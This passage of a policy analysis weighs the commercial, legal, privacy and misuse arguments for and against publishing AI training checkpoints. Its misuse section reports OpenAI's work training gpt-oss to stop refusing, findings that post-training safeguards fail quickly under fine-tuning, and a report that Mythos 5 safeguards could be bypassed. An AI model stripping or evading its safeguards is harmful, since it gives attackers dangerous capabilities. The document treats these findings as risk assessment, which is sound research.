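Checkpoints might also reveal instabilities. Training error sometimes spikes, and *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) found that a 100-million-parameter model's final error was about 0.02 higher when annealing began just after a spike. The paper recommends waiting for the error to settle or returning to a checkpoint from before the spike. A closely spaced series of checkpoints would show a rival a spike that the developer had trained through. If the developer had gone back instead, it would probably publish only the checkpoints from the successful attempt, and the rival would miss the more instructive failure. A restart after a hardware fault leaves almost no trace if the software restores everything needed to resume exactly.

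Older experiments on image classifiers suggest that a network's weights hold information about how it was trained. *Classifying the classifier* (2020) analyses 16,000 small networks and finds that a small fraction of a network's weights can reveal its initialization method and training algorithm. These were finished networks, so publishing final weights may already reveal part of the training method. In *Introspection*, Sinha, Mukherjee and colleagues (2017) used the training history of a handwritten-digit classifier to train a network that predicts weight changes, then used its predictions to speed up the training of other image classifiers. One network's history can therefore help to train another, but a rival developer already has the histories of its own models to learn from.

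Even a complete series of checkpoints would not show rivals why a training run worked. In the Agaram run, the training error dropped when annealing began, but the developer had lowered the learning rate, changed the data mixture and lengthened the context at the same time. Even the developer could not tell from the error curve how much each change contributed. Developers answer such questions with separate experiments, as Ai2 did when it compared candidate mixtures for Olmo 3, and the main run's checkpoints do not contain the results.

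Checkpoints also do not contain the training code, the software that collects and filters the text, or the environments for reinforcement learning, which are the tasks a model attempts and the programs that grade its answers. A rival could see from post-training checkpoints that a model had become much better at programming over a thousand steps, but the rival would still have to write the tasks and the graders.

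### How much rivals can learn elsewhere

Rivals can often learn how a model was trained from a published report, without needing a checkpoint. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) reconstructs the learning-rate schedule, batch size and other settings of Huawei's Pangu-Ultra from its documentation. From these it predicts when in training the model would best retain the data it was given, and finds that Huawei had introduced its high-quality data at about that time. The report on a set of French and English models, *Gaperon* (2025), describes how the developers cut the learning rate by a factor of √10 or switched to another of six data mixtures when progress stalled. OpenAI published no such account of GPT-4, however, so rivals would have learned much more from its checkpoints than from its report.

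Staff also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. An engineer may know which experiments failed and why the company chose one schedule over another, which no checkpoint records. A rival can also train its own model on answers from a competitor's paid service, and so copy some of the finished product's behaviour without learning how the competitor pretrained it. It is hard to measure how much rivals learn in these ways. Both reduce how much secrecy a developer can protect by withholding checkpoints, but a leak to one competitor still does less harm than publication to all of them.

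Fully open developers challenge the commercial argument more directly. In September 2026, Reuters reported that IFM, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, had released six K2 Horizon models, the largest with 375 billion parameters, along with their data, code and intermediate checkpoints. The institute's founder, Eric Xing, said the release was meant to show that openness and competitive performance are "not mutually exclusive". That is his own assessment, and the release was part of the United Arab Emirates' effort to become a centre for AI. An institute with that aim gains directly from attention and goodwill, which a company that has to recover its training costs from customers might value less.

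Outside research on published checkpoints can help the developer that released them. Springer and colleagues depended on public checkpoints for their tests of existing models, and Rofin and colleagues measured sensitivity in five models with published checkpoints. A developer could use their findings to decide when to stop pretraining or how long to anneal, but so could rivals that had published nothing. The developer learns more about its own model than its rivals do, although Qi and colleagues warn that an intermediate checkpoint can look worse than it is because its learning rate has not yet fallen. They trained more than 100 models of their own partly to avoid this problem. Nobody has quantified these benefits, or those of goodwill and hiring, so whether the losses from publishing exceed the gains remains a matter of judgement.

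### Two years after retirement

One way to test the commercial argument is to ask whether a developer would still lose anything by publishing the checkpoints of a model it retired two years ago.

The best argument for "no" is that the checkpoints have almost no reuse value left. The developer no longer sells the model, and a rival would gain little by saving 80% of the cost of training an outdated model when it could download a recent open-weight one such as Kimi K3. Even a closed developer would therefore have little reuse value to protect. Google DeepMind's reported six-month embargo on "strategic" papers also suggests that it expects some competitive knowledge to lose much of its value well within two years.

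The strongest argument that old checkpoints could still help rivals is that training recipes can stay in use longer than the models they produce. Tian and colleagues trace the warmup-stable-decay schedule to a 2024 paper, and Shopify and the developer of Agaram were still using it in 2026. A company might rely on a private technique for just as long, or train several generations of models on much the same data mixture. Its old checkpoints could then reveal something about its current models, and if it published a second series, rivals could see what had changed between generations.

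Other developers, however, adopted warmup-stable-decay because its inventors explained it publicly. A rival would have found it much harder to discover from the weights alone. A company might still have a particular technique to protect, and outsiders could not rule this out. But publishing checkpoints after two years generally seems to do a company little competitive harm, especially if it releases only pretraining weights and keeps the optimizer state, data and post-training checkpoints private. For example, competitors would probably gain little now from GPT-2's intermediate checkpoints from 2019, if OpenAI still has them.

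## What checkpoints reveal about the training data

Retiring a model does little to protect its developer in a dispute over training data, because a copyright claim can last longer than the product. Checkpoints might matter in such a dispute. A model's weights change in response to the text it trains on, so the difference between two checkpoints holds some trace of all the text the model trained on between them. This trace is hard to decipher, and most experiments on how much of it people can recover used small models.

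### From text to weights and back

In plain gradient descent, the simplest training method, the software works out a gradient for each example in a batch, averages them, multiplies the average by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weights. Adding up all the steps from one checkpoint to the next gives

*w*(later) − *w*(earlier) = −(η₁*g*₁ + η₂*g*₂ + … + ηₙ*g*ₙ)

where *g*₁ is the average gradient of the first batch after the earlier checkpoint, η₁ is the learning rate at that step, and so on. The difference is the sum of the gradients of everything the model read in the interval, each times its learning rate, with the sign reversed. Anyone who has both checkpoints can calculate the left-hand side by subtraction. The hard part is getting from the total on the right to the individual texts.

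A simple model has two weights, both zero, and makes a prediction by multiplying each weight by the matching part of its input and adding the results. Its input is (3, 1) and the correct answer is 2. The model predicts 0, so its error is −2. If training minimizes half the squared error, the gradient is the error times the input, or (−6, −2). With a learning rate of 0.1, one training step changes the weights to (0.6, 0.2). The new weights point in the same direction as the input, so an outsider who sees the weights before and after the step can tell that the first part of the input was three times the second. The outsider can't tell how large the input was, because an input of (6, 2) with a correct answer of 1 would have produced the same weights.

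If the same batch also contains a second example, with input (1, −2) and target 1, that example's gradient is (−1, 2), the average of the two gradients is (−3.5, 0), and the new weights are (0.35, 0). Neither input points in that direction, and infinitely many other pairs of examples would have produced the same weights. But an outsider who already had the second example could double the change to undo the averaging, then subtract that example's contribution of (0.1, −0.2) to recover the first example's contribution of (0.6, 0.2). How much an outsider can recover therefore depends on how much of the data they already know.

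Adam makes the trace harder to read because it divides each weight's average gradient by that gradient's typical recent size. On the first step the two are the same size, so the update keeps only the gradient's sign. In the example with one input, both weights would move by 0.1, to (0.1, 0.1), and the three-to-one ratio would disappear. Later steps keep more information, but the change between checkpoints is no longer a simple sum of gradients. Adam rescales each gradient by an amount that depends on earlier steps, and its running average includes gradients from text the model read before the earlier checkpoint. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whatever the text. The optimizer state would help an outsider undo some of the rescaling, so a developer worried about its data has a reason to withhold that state.

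### How far apart the checkpoints are

In the toy model, adding one example was enough to hide the input. In Pythia, about a million sequences contribute to the difference between two regular checkpoints. The outsider also lacks the weights from the steps in between, and each gradient depends on the weights at its step. Even if a developer published a checkpoint after every step, each difference would still combine the contributions of a whole batch.

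Checkpoint spacing still matters, as a simple average shows. Suppose 99 employees earn $50,000 on average, and the average rises to $50,300 when one more person joins. The newcomer must earn $80,000. If ten people had joined at once, the same calculation would give only their average salary. *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models* (Jagielski, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses a general version of this example. Given one average over *n* records of *d* numbers each, an outsider can reliably tell whether a particular record went into it only if *d* is much larger than *n*. Given the averages before and after *t* new records are added, the outsider can work out the average of the new records alone, so *d* only has to be much larger than *t*. Publishing more closely spaced checkpoints makes *t* smaller.

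An experiment at Microsoft shows the effect of spacing in small language models. Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, planted made-up phrases such as "NASA used deadly carbon devices" in the training text. They then measured how much an update to the model raised the probability of each word in a phrase and added up the increases, so a five-word phrase could score at most 5.

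In one test, researchers trained a model on part of a collection of Reddit comments, then on an equal amount of new comments mixed with the planted phrase, which made up about one token in 100,000. The phrase scored 3.27. In another test, they also trained the model on a third batch of comments, without the phrase, before taking the second snapshot, and the score fell to 0.26.

Each third of the collection held roughly six million tokens, while Pythia's regular checkpoints are about two billion tokens apart, so a single appearance of a rare phrase might leave little trace by the next checkpoint. The comparison is loose, since a large model probably retains a rare phrase for much longer than these small networks did. But a series of checkpoints is still more useful than the final weights alone, because it includes a checkpoint saved relatively soon after the model read each text, while the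 final weights were saved soon after only the last texts.

Comparing two snapshots also exposed phrases that nobody had planted. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues retrained a model on the Reddit comments plus messages from a newsgroup about Middle Eastern politics. They then searched for the phrases starting with "Turkey" whose probability had risen most, and "Turkey searched an American plane" ranked second. The phrase appeared six times in the newsgroup and never in the Reddit comments. When they ran the same search with only the updated model, the phrase was not among the top 10,000 results.

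A developer could reduce the leak by training with differential privacy, which caps each example's gradient and adds noise to limit any single example's influence. In the Microsoft tests, the score of one planted phrase fell from 3.94 to less than 0.001 under the stricter of two settings, but the model's accuracy at predicting the next word also fell, from about 23% to 12%. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues had more hope for a service that returns only the few most likely words. A developer that publishes its checkpoints can't use this defence, because anyone can run them without the restriction.

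### Recovering data that does the same job

The planted-phrase experiments used models that are tiny by current standards. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) used more recent models, including the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. The setting they studied is already common, since many open-weight developers publish both a base model and a post-trained version, which amount to two checkpoints of one model.

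Their method, SELECT, starts with a large pool of public text and no knowledge of the real fine-tuning data. For each text in the pool, it calculates the gradient at the base model's weights, using only the last layer to save computation. It then builds up a set of texts one at a time, choosing each so that their total gradient points as closely as possible in the direction from the base model to the fine-tuned one. When Morris and colleagues instead chose the texts whose individual gradients best matched this direction, they got many near-duplicates, and training on them produced a worse model than training on randomly chosen texts.

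They tested the method by training a fresh model on the selected texts. In the classification tests, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10,000 examples, then selected 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, which the fine-tuned model labelled.

| Task | Random passages | Selected passages | Real fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopedia categories (DBPedia) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
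| Film reviews (IMDB) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

For the 3-billion-parameter Llama, the selected texts lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 3.31 to 2.30. The real data lowered it to 2.01. The method found a useful substitute for the real data but did not recover it, since the selected texts had about 85% vocabulary overlap with the real data, no more than random texts did.

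A substitute might be enough for a rival, but it wouldn't tell a novelist whether a company used her book. Morris and colleagues did find that the results came closer to the real data when they mixed more of it into the pool, and they suggest that someone could locate leaked fine-tuning data this way. But choosing at random from such a pool would also turn up more of the real data.

Their results agree with the arithmetic on optimizers. On the smaller Llama, the selected texts gave a perplexity of 1.97 when the original developer had used plain gradient descent, 2.15 with Adam and 2.44 with Adam plus weight decay. Morris and colleagues also considered having only the two endpoints a serious handicap, and created artificial checkpoints by interpolating between them. Real checkpoints may not be much better, since they gave slightly larger errors than interpolated ones in the WARP experiments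 on recovering data proportions. Both studies examined fine-tuning on thousands of examples, whereas an interval of pretraining covers a million or more.

### Testing for a text you already have

The novelist already has her book, so she only needs to test whether it was in the model's training set, not reconstruct it. This test is called membership inference. The simplest version measures the model's loss (its prediction error) on the text and assumes that models predict text they were trained on better. But a model also predicts clichés well, even in text it wasn't trained on. A better version subtracts the loss of a second, reference model on the same text. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) describes both versions and calls detecting language models' training data a difficult problem.

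*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Google DeepMind, is the largest test of how well this can work. The team trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. For each attack, they trained 128 reference models on random halves of a collection of web text. Any given text was in the training data of about half of these models, so the team could learn how the loss on it differed between those models and the rest, and compare the target model with both groups.

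The measure of success was the chance that the test ranks a random training text above a random text the model has not seen, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. For models trained once through a dataset of about the recommended size, the test's best score was 0.699, on a model with 85 million parameters. It scored only 0.553 on the 1-billion-parameter model. Under the rule for averages, a 140-million-parameter model trained on 7 million examples should have been an easy target, but the test scored 0.683 on it. The rule assumes that the outsider sees every number in the average, while this test used only the model's loss on each text.

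Repetition made a larger difference. When a 44-million-parameter model trained twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the score rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Texts the model read later in training were also easier to detect, which is consistent with the Microsoft results and suggests that checkpoints would help detect texts from early in the run. However, the learning rate is low late in training, so the most recent texts change the weights less.

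Even the texts that Hayes and colleagues identified with most confidence would be doubtful evidence. Of the 1,000 texts that the test scored highest for one model, 287 were not in its training data. The other 713 were, but detecting them did not show that the model could reproduce them. The team could not get it to reproduce any of them with reasonable effort, and the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

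Earlier studies reported scores of around 0.8 for simpler tests, but Hayes and colleagues explain that many of these studies compared texts from before a model's training cutoff with texts from after it. The tests could succeed by recognizing newer subjects and language. A claimant faces a similar problem, because measuring the test's false alarm rate for her book would require a copy of the model trained without it. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) cites a 2024 paper by Zhang, Das, Kamath and Tramèr titled *Membership inference attacks cannot prove that a model was trained on your data*.

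Several snapshots of a model can make the test much more accurate. Jagielski and colleagues ran a standard test on a model before and after it trained on new data, then combined the two scores. On a collection of small clothing images, accuracy rose from 52%, barely better than chance, to 79%. They also tried to identify which of several updates included a given example, much as someone with a series of checkpoints might.

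*Membership Inference Attacks by Exploiting Loss Trajectory* (2022) infers whether an example was in a model's training data from how the model's loss on that example changed during training. An attacker normally sees only the finished model, so they train an imitation of it and record the loss at each stage of the imitation's training. With published checkpoints, they could measure how the original model's loss changed.

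*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) tests whether a text was in a language model's fine-tuning data by comparing the fine-tuned model with the pretrained version it came from. It compares them only on words that the fine-tuned model predicts wrongly, because both versions predict the easy words well. If the text was in the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned model tends to give the correct word a higher probability than the pretrained version does, even though it still ranks another word first.

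### Whether open weights settle the question

Reviewing earlier research, Zingg and colleagues report that membership inference is "only marginally stronger" on open-weight models than on closed ones. They also note that these tests are generally weak against foundation models, the broadly trained models on which others build, and stronger against fine-tuned ones. The small difference between open and closed models might suggest that publishing more weights would also be harmless.

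Even if an outsider could learn little more from a finished model's weights than from querying it, they could learn much more from a second version, because comparing the two shows how the model changed. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues and Jagielski and colleagues assumed an outsider who could only query the models, and in both studies a second snapshot helped a great deal.

The positive results may not hold for large-scale pretraining, because they come from small models, images or fine-tuning, where each example accounts for more of the change. A pretraining interval is more like the wide gap in the Microsoft experiment than the narrow one. Pythia would be a good model to test this on because its data order is public. Researchers could compare texts the model was trained on during a given interval with similar texts it was trained on at another time, which would avoid the problem of cutoff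 dates.

Testing many checkpoints also makes false alarms more likely. Pythia's 154 checkpoints have 153 intervals between them. If someone tested a text on each interval, with a 1% chance of a false alarm each time, and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be almost 80%. A stricter threshold would lower that chance but miss more real cases. Someone who knew the data order could avoid the problem by testing only the interval in which the model supposedly trained on the text, but they wouldn't need the test, because the record of the data order would already show whether the model had trained on it.

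### Evidence in a lawsuit

A claimant in a copyright case might want to prove that a developer used a work, and perhaps also that the model memorized it. A record of the data order is direct evidence of use, and checkpoints could add evidence of memorization. Suppose a model could not continue a passage at step 57,000, trained on the claimant's copy soon afterwards, and could continue the passage at step 58,000. The developer would then find it harder to argue that the model had learned the passage from quotations elsewhere. A dated log would also show when the model was trained on the work. If the publisher had objected in March and the training took place in May, the claimant could argue that the developer acted knowingly.

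The same checkpoints could help the developer. If none of them could reproduce the passage, even those saved just after the model trained on it, that would support the argument that the model never memorized it.

Courts have so far decided cases without this kind of evidence. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US federal judge ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use, but that acquiring pirated copies and keeping them in a permanent library was not. Two days later, the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* ruled for Meta because the authors had not produced enough evidence of harm to the market for their books. Neither group of authors had to use the weights to prove that a model had trained on their work.

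European courts have paid more attention to what a model contains. The German music-rights society GEMA sued OpenAI, and in November 2025 a Munich court held that song lyrics memorized in a model were copies. The court established memorization by comparing the lyrics with the chatbot's answers. In the same month, London's High Court held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image model was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the works. If other courts followed the Munich reasoning, publishing checkpoints could itself create liability. An intermediate checkpoint might contain a text that the finished model no longer contains, and each checkpoint containing it might count as another copy. No court decision described here goes that far.

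In the United States, withholding checkpoints protects a developer only partly, because a claimant whose case gets far enough can ask the court to order the developer to hand over relevant records. It mainly protects against people who have not yet sued and don't know whether they have a case. If the checkpoints were published, these people could examine them for evidence before hiring a lawyer.

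Zingg and colleagues argue that closed data makes it harder to prove that a model trained on a particular work, while open data gives anyone a searchable record and indisputable proof. They report that legal uncertainty has already led developers to publish less training data. They also say that NVIDIA withholds part of the Nemotron data because it lacks the right to redistribute it. That reason applies to the text itself, and would not obviously prevent NVIDIA from publishing a checkpoint or a list of the documents the model was trained on at each step.

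The legal reason for withholding checkpoints is still an inference. OpenAI did not give it when asked about its training data, and neither did DeepSeek when asked for checkpoints. A company has little incentive to say publicly that it fears what its records would show, so the lack of such a statement is weak evidence either way.

Legal risk probably explains why developers keep data order secret better than it explains why they withhold checkpoints. A list of training documents would show directly which works were used, whereas most claimants with only the weights would have to rely on an uncertain statistical test. The test would be less uncertain for texts repeated many times in training and for small collections used late in training, such as licensed archives or customer data used for fine-tuning. A developer with such material has more reason to worry about publishing the checkpoints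 from before and after training on it, even without the data order.

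## Misuse and theft

OpenAI gave misuse as its reason for withholding GPT-2, and discussions of weight secrecy often combine misuse with theft. If publishing a checkpoint would help someone do harm, that is a reason to keep it secret. The need to guard weights against hackers and foreign governments can't justify secrecy by itself, because theft is a concern only if the developer has already decided, for some other reason, not to let anyone download the file.

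Pretraining checkpoints come from before the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Some may contain knowledge or habits that later training suppressed, and a developer can't take a file back once people have copied it. These premises of the misuse argument are mostly undisputed, but it is harder to determine how much danger a checkpoint adds to what people can already download.

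### Checkpoints that do not refuse

A checkpoint without refusals would help a malicious user less if the refusals were easy to remove from the finished model. OpenAI tested how easily they could be removed from gpt-oss before releasing it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could train an existing model further but could not train a comparable one from scratch. They then trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models further, as this attacker might.

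Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to almost zero, and it kept its general ability. The team had training software that few attackers have, but they cite earlier research in which simpler methods removed the safeguards of other open-weight models. A gpt-oss checkpoint from before refusal training would therefore have saved a capable attacker little work. It would probably also have been less useful to the attacker, because it would have missed some of the reinforcement learning that made the finished model good at reasoning.

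The team then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it meaningfully helps novices create known biological threats. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the others. On four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing.

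The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level contest problems stayed below o3's, and their slight rise was within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High capability in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss.

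The comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open-weight models in the same way. But it may understate what gpt-oss could do, because they used small training sets and basic tools, and did not try restoring the text that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data. The tests date from August 2025, and the strongest closed models have since become more capable.

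### Checkpoints and filtered data

Developers filter text before a model trains on it, so a filter in place from the start protects every checkpoint in the run. Earlier checkpoints are less protected only if the developer added or tightened the filter partway through.

Filtering training data can be a much more durable safeguard than refusal training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of annealing data. Some trained on all of it. For others, the team removed documents containing terms associated with biological threats, which were 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. In a third version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged annealing documents, and the team removed only about half of them, or 4.96% of all annealing documents.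 The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with questions about harmless biology that stands in for more dangerous knowledge. The filtered models scored no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall. The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on relevant scientific text. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what safeguards added in post-training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text weakened the post-training safeguards but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

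The protection has limits. Three hundred million tokens is about 0.05% of what the models trained on, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run thousands. They think collecting good text would be harder, since the dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make. The filtered models could also use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, and no combination of defences held against the strongest combined attack. The models were small and had no instruction tuning, so larger ones might behave differently.

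OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that partial filtering is less effective. The company had roughly halved the text from several biology-related datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had not had the same reduction, after training both to stop refusing. The two models were about equally good at biology, as they were at general subjects, possibly because a model can still learn a fact that appears in many documents when half of them are removed.

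Whether earlier checkpoints are more dangerous than the final weights depends on how the developer made the model safe. If it removed dangerous text from the data before training, every checkpoint lacks that knowledge, as the final model does. If it trained on everything and suppressed the knowledge afterwards, the earlier checkpoints contain it in a more accessible form. This difference may currently be small. O'Brien and colleagues report that existing post-training safeguards fail within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, often fewer. If someone invents one that lasts, checkpoints from before it is applied will be more dangerous relative to the final weights, and developers will have more reason to withhold them.

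Outsiders usually can't tell which of these methods a frontier developer relies on. Several companies have said they filter their pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

Filtering pretraining data may work less well against abusive behavior than against dangerous knowledge. Earlier studies that filtered out toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a precise scientific fact comes from a small number of documents, whereas abusive behavior does not depend on precise knowledge. A pretraining checkpoint may therefore write insults or slurs that post-training later discouraged, even if the developer filtered its data carefully. Many public models can already produce such text, so the checkpoint would probably embarrass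 its developer more than it would help anyone do harm. A company might unknowingly put it into a product, but a clear label would make that unlikely.

### What a checkpoint adds to the danger

A checkpoint adds danger to the extent that it lets a malicious user do more than they could with everything already public. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight for gpt-oss than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do little about misuse after publishing the weights.

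Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best public model scores 40 on a test of some dangerous ability after an attacker retrains it. After similar retraining, a closed developer's checkpoints from 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the way through a training run would score 15, 30, 45 and 60. Publishing the first two would add nothing to what the attacker can already do, while the third would add 5 points and the last would add 20. A real assessment would need many tests, but the example shows why misuse is a reason to withhold only the checkpoints that are more capable than any public model, not the whole run. As public models improve, fewer checkpoints meet that condition.

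The comparison also depends on what the developer has released from the same run.

| Already public | What an early pretraining checkpoint adds | What a late pretraining checkpoint adds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the run | Little, if other public models are stronger | Possibly most of the finished model's dangerous knowledge, with no refusals |
| The final weights | Almost nothing | A small saving of work, or more if the finished model has a durable safeguard |
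| The final weights and the base model | Almost nothing | Almost nothing, unless the last part of pretraining suppressed something |

The misuse argument is strongest for late checkpoints of a closed frontier model. Wallace and colleagues ran their own tests on a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss, which they considered similar in capability to the released model. A closed developer that published such a checkpoint could no longer control who used the model or monitor those users. A late pretraining checkpoint would need post-training before it could do complicated tasks reliably, but a well-funded group could do that training. A checkpoint from before annealing may even be slightly easier to train further.

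Publishing a late checkpoint could also make the developer's current product less secure. According to Zingg and colleagues, adversaries can improve their attacks by using knowledge of a model's weights and, to some extent, of its data and training pipeline. A late checkpoint shares much of its training with the product built from it, so a weakness found in the checkpoint might also exist in the product. Post-training changes the model, so it is uncertain how often this would happen. The risk to the product would end when the developer retired it.

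The misuse argument is very weak for an open-weight developer that has published its base model. It is somewhat stronger for a developer that has published only the post-trained model, but the gpt-oss experiment suggests that it is still weak.

Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open-weight releases could reach a dangerous level of capability even if each was only slightly more capable than the last. Publishing checkpoints would make this easy to overlook. In the example above, a developer could publish 20 checkpoints between scores of 40 and 60 and claim that each added a single point. It would be better to compare the whole series with what was public before the first checkpoint than to judge each release separately.

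### Releases cannot be undone

A company that offers a model as a service can correct a fault for all its users or switch the model off. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, points out that developers can't recall published weights, and that people can bypass the safeguards built into them. Zingg and colleagues add that a developer can't enforce an output filter on someone else's computer and has no robust, cheap way to patch a model. The developer could retrain it, but people would still have the old copies.

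A published checkpoint can't be withdrawn, which makes mistakes worse but doesn't make a harmless file dangerous. Suppose a developer publishes a checkpoint, and a year later researchers find that it has an ability the developer's tests missed. If the final weights are also public, they probably have the same ability, and withdrawing the checkpoint would do little good even if it were possible. If the final weights are secret, the mistake could be serious. The developer can reduce this risk by waiting until it retires the model, when users and testers will have had years to discover what it can do. Irreversibility is therefore a better argument for delay than for permanent secrecy.

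The developer could also train each checkpoint to refuse harmful requests before publishing it. This would protect against casual misuse, but it would change the weights that researchers want to study, and determined users could remove the refusals.

### Studying how dangerous abilities arise

Secrecy also hinders safety work, because outsiders can't tell from the final weights whether a dangerous ability developed gradually over the run or appeared during annealing. If most of the ability came from a small set of selected annealing data, a developer could filter that set closely instead of searching trillions of tokens. If it developed gradually from ordinary scientific text, filtering would be harder and would remove more useful knowledge.

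O'Brien and colleagues released their models partly so that outsiders could compare one trained on the full data with one trained on filtered data, and see how removing text affects a model's behaviour and internal structure. The team withheld the removed documents as a precaution, which shows that a developer can publish weights for safety research without publishing the most sensitive text.

Small models are enough for some of these questions. O'Brien and colleagues needed a model that knew some of the relevant biology, and one with 6.9 billion parameters was large enough. Small models are less useful for studying abilities that only large models have. Wallace and colleagues found that when gpt-oss failed at cybersecurity tasks, the cause was usually a general weakness, such as using time poorly or giving up on a promising approach too soon. A small model that never overcomes these weaknesses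 can't show how a larger one does. Researchers would learn most about such abilities from the checkpoints that are most dangerous to publish.

Outside evaluators might examine those checkpoints privately, although developers may fear leaks. In other cases, publication would involve less of a compromise. For example, OpenAI has already published the final weights of gpt-oss and tested what an attacker could do with them. Publishing the model's post-training checkpoints would let outsiders study how reinforcement learning improved its use of tools, and would probably add little danger. OpenAI's published findings on misuse don't justify withholding these checkpoints, though the company might have commercial or other reasons.

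### Guarding weights against theft

Theft matters most for models that are not yet public. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) argues that a foreign government that wanted to catch up with the leading American companies would have to steal their internal models "hot off the GPU racks". If it stole a model only after its release, it would still be months behind. Training a frontier model cost nearly $1 billion by the essay's estimate, so theft might also be cheaper than competing.

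A late checkpoint would serve a thief almost as well as the finished model, and a long training run produces many of them. A company that secured its final weights but left late checkpoints in ordinary storage would therefore gain little. In 2024 RAND, an American research organization, proposed a scale for rating how strong an attack a developer can resist. As AI Frontiers describes it, the scale runs from SL1, enough to deter hobbyists, to SL5, which should withstand the world's most capable attackers. It would make sense to protect late checkpoints to the same level as the final weights.

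Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5 described the model's security as aligned with RAND's SL2, a fairly modest level. An essay in AI Frontiers describes SL5 as too expensive for any single company, partly because it would slow down research. The essay also lists several security lapses. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers designed their models. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. As the essay describes them, neither case involved the theft of weights, but both show that outsiders can get into systems that companies meant to keep private.

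The risk of theft gives developers a reason to encrypt their checkpoints, restrict access to them and perhaps delete the ones they no longer need, but not a reason to avoid publishing them. Security rules are meant to stop people from taking files without permission, and the owner can still give permission. At most, security makes publication less convenient, since staff have to move the files out of a protected system and make sure they release only the right ones.

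The theft argument usually includes the unstated reason that a foreign government would gain from having the model. That could be a good reason for secrecy, but it is a form of the misuse argument, or of the commercial argument applied to countries instead of companies. Like the commercial argument, it weakens as the model ages.

### US export controls

The US government has twice applied export controls to AI models. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a licensing category for the weights of certain models. According to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*, the rule exempted open-weight models, as well as closed models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about a hundredth as many operations.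 If BIS had counted only the operations performed before each checkpoint was saved, the early checkpoints of even a very large run would have fallen below the limit.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, formally removed the category for model weights. The new controls mainly cover computing power. BIS (2026) said it wanted to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions by using advanced chips and servers remotely.

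In the second case, on 12 June 2026, the department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models or giving any foreign person access to them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. According to press reports, another company had warned officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use them to find unknown software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

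On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted a list of trusted partners from its export controls on Claude Mythos 5. Four days later it ended the controls on both Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that exporting the models no longer required a licence (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

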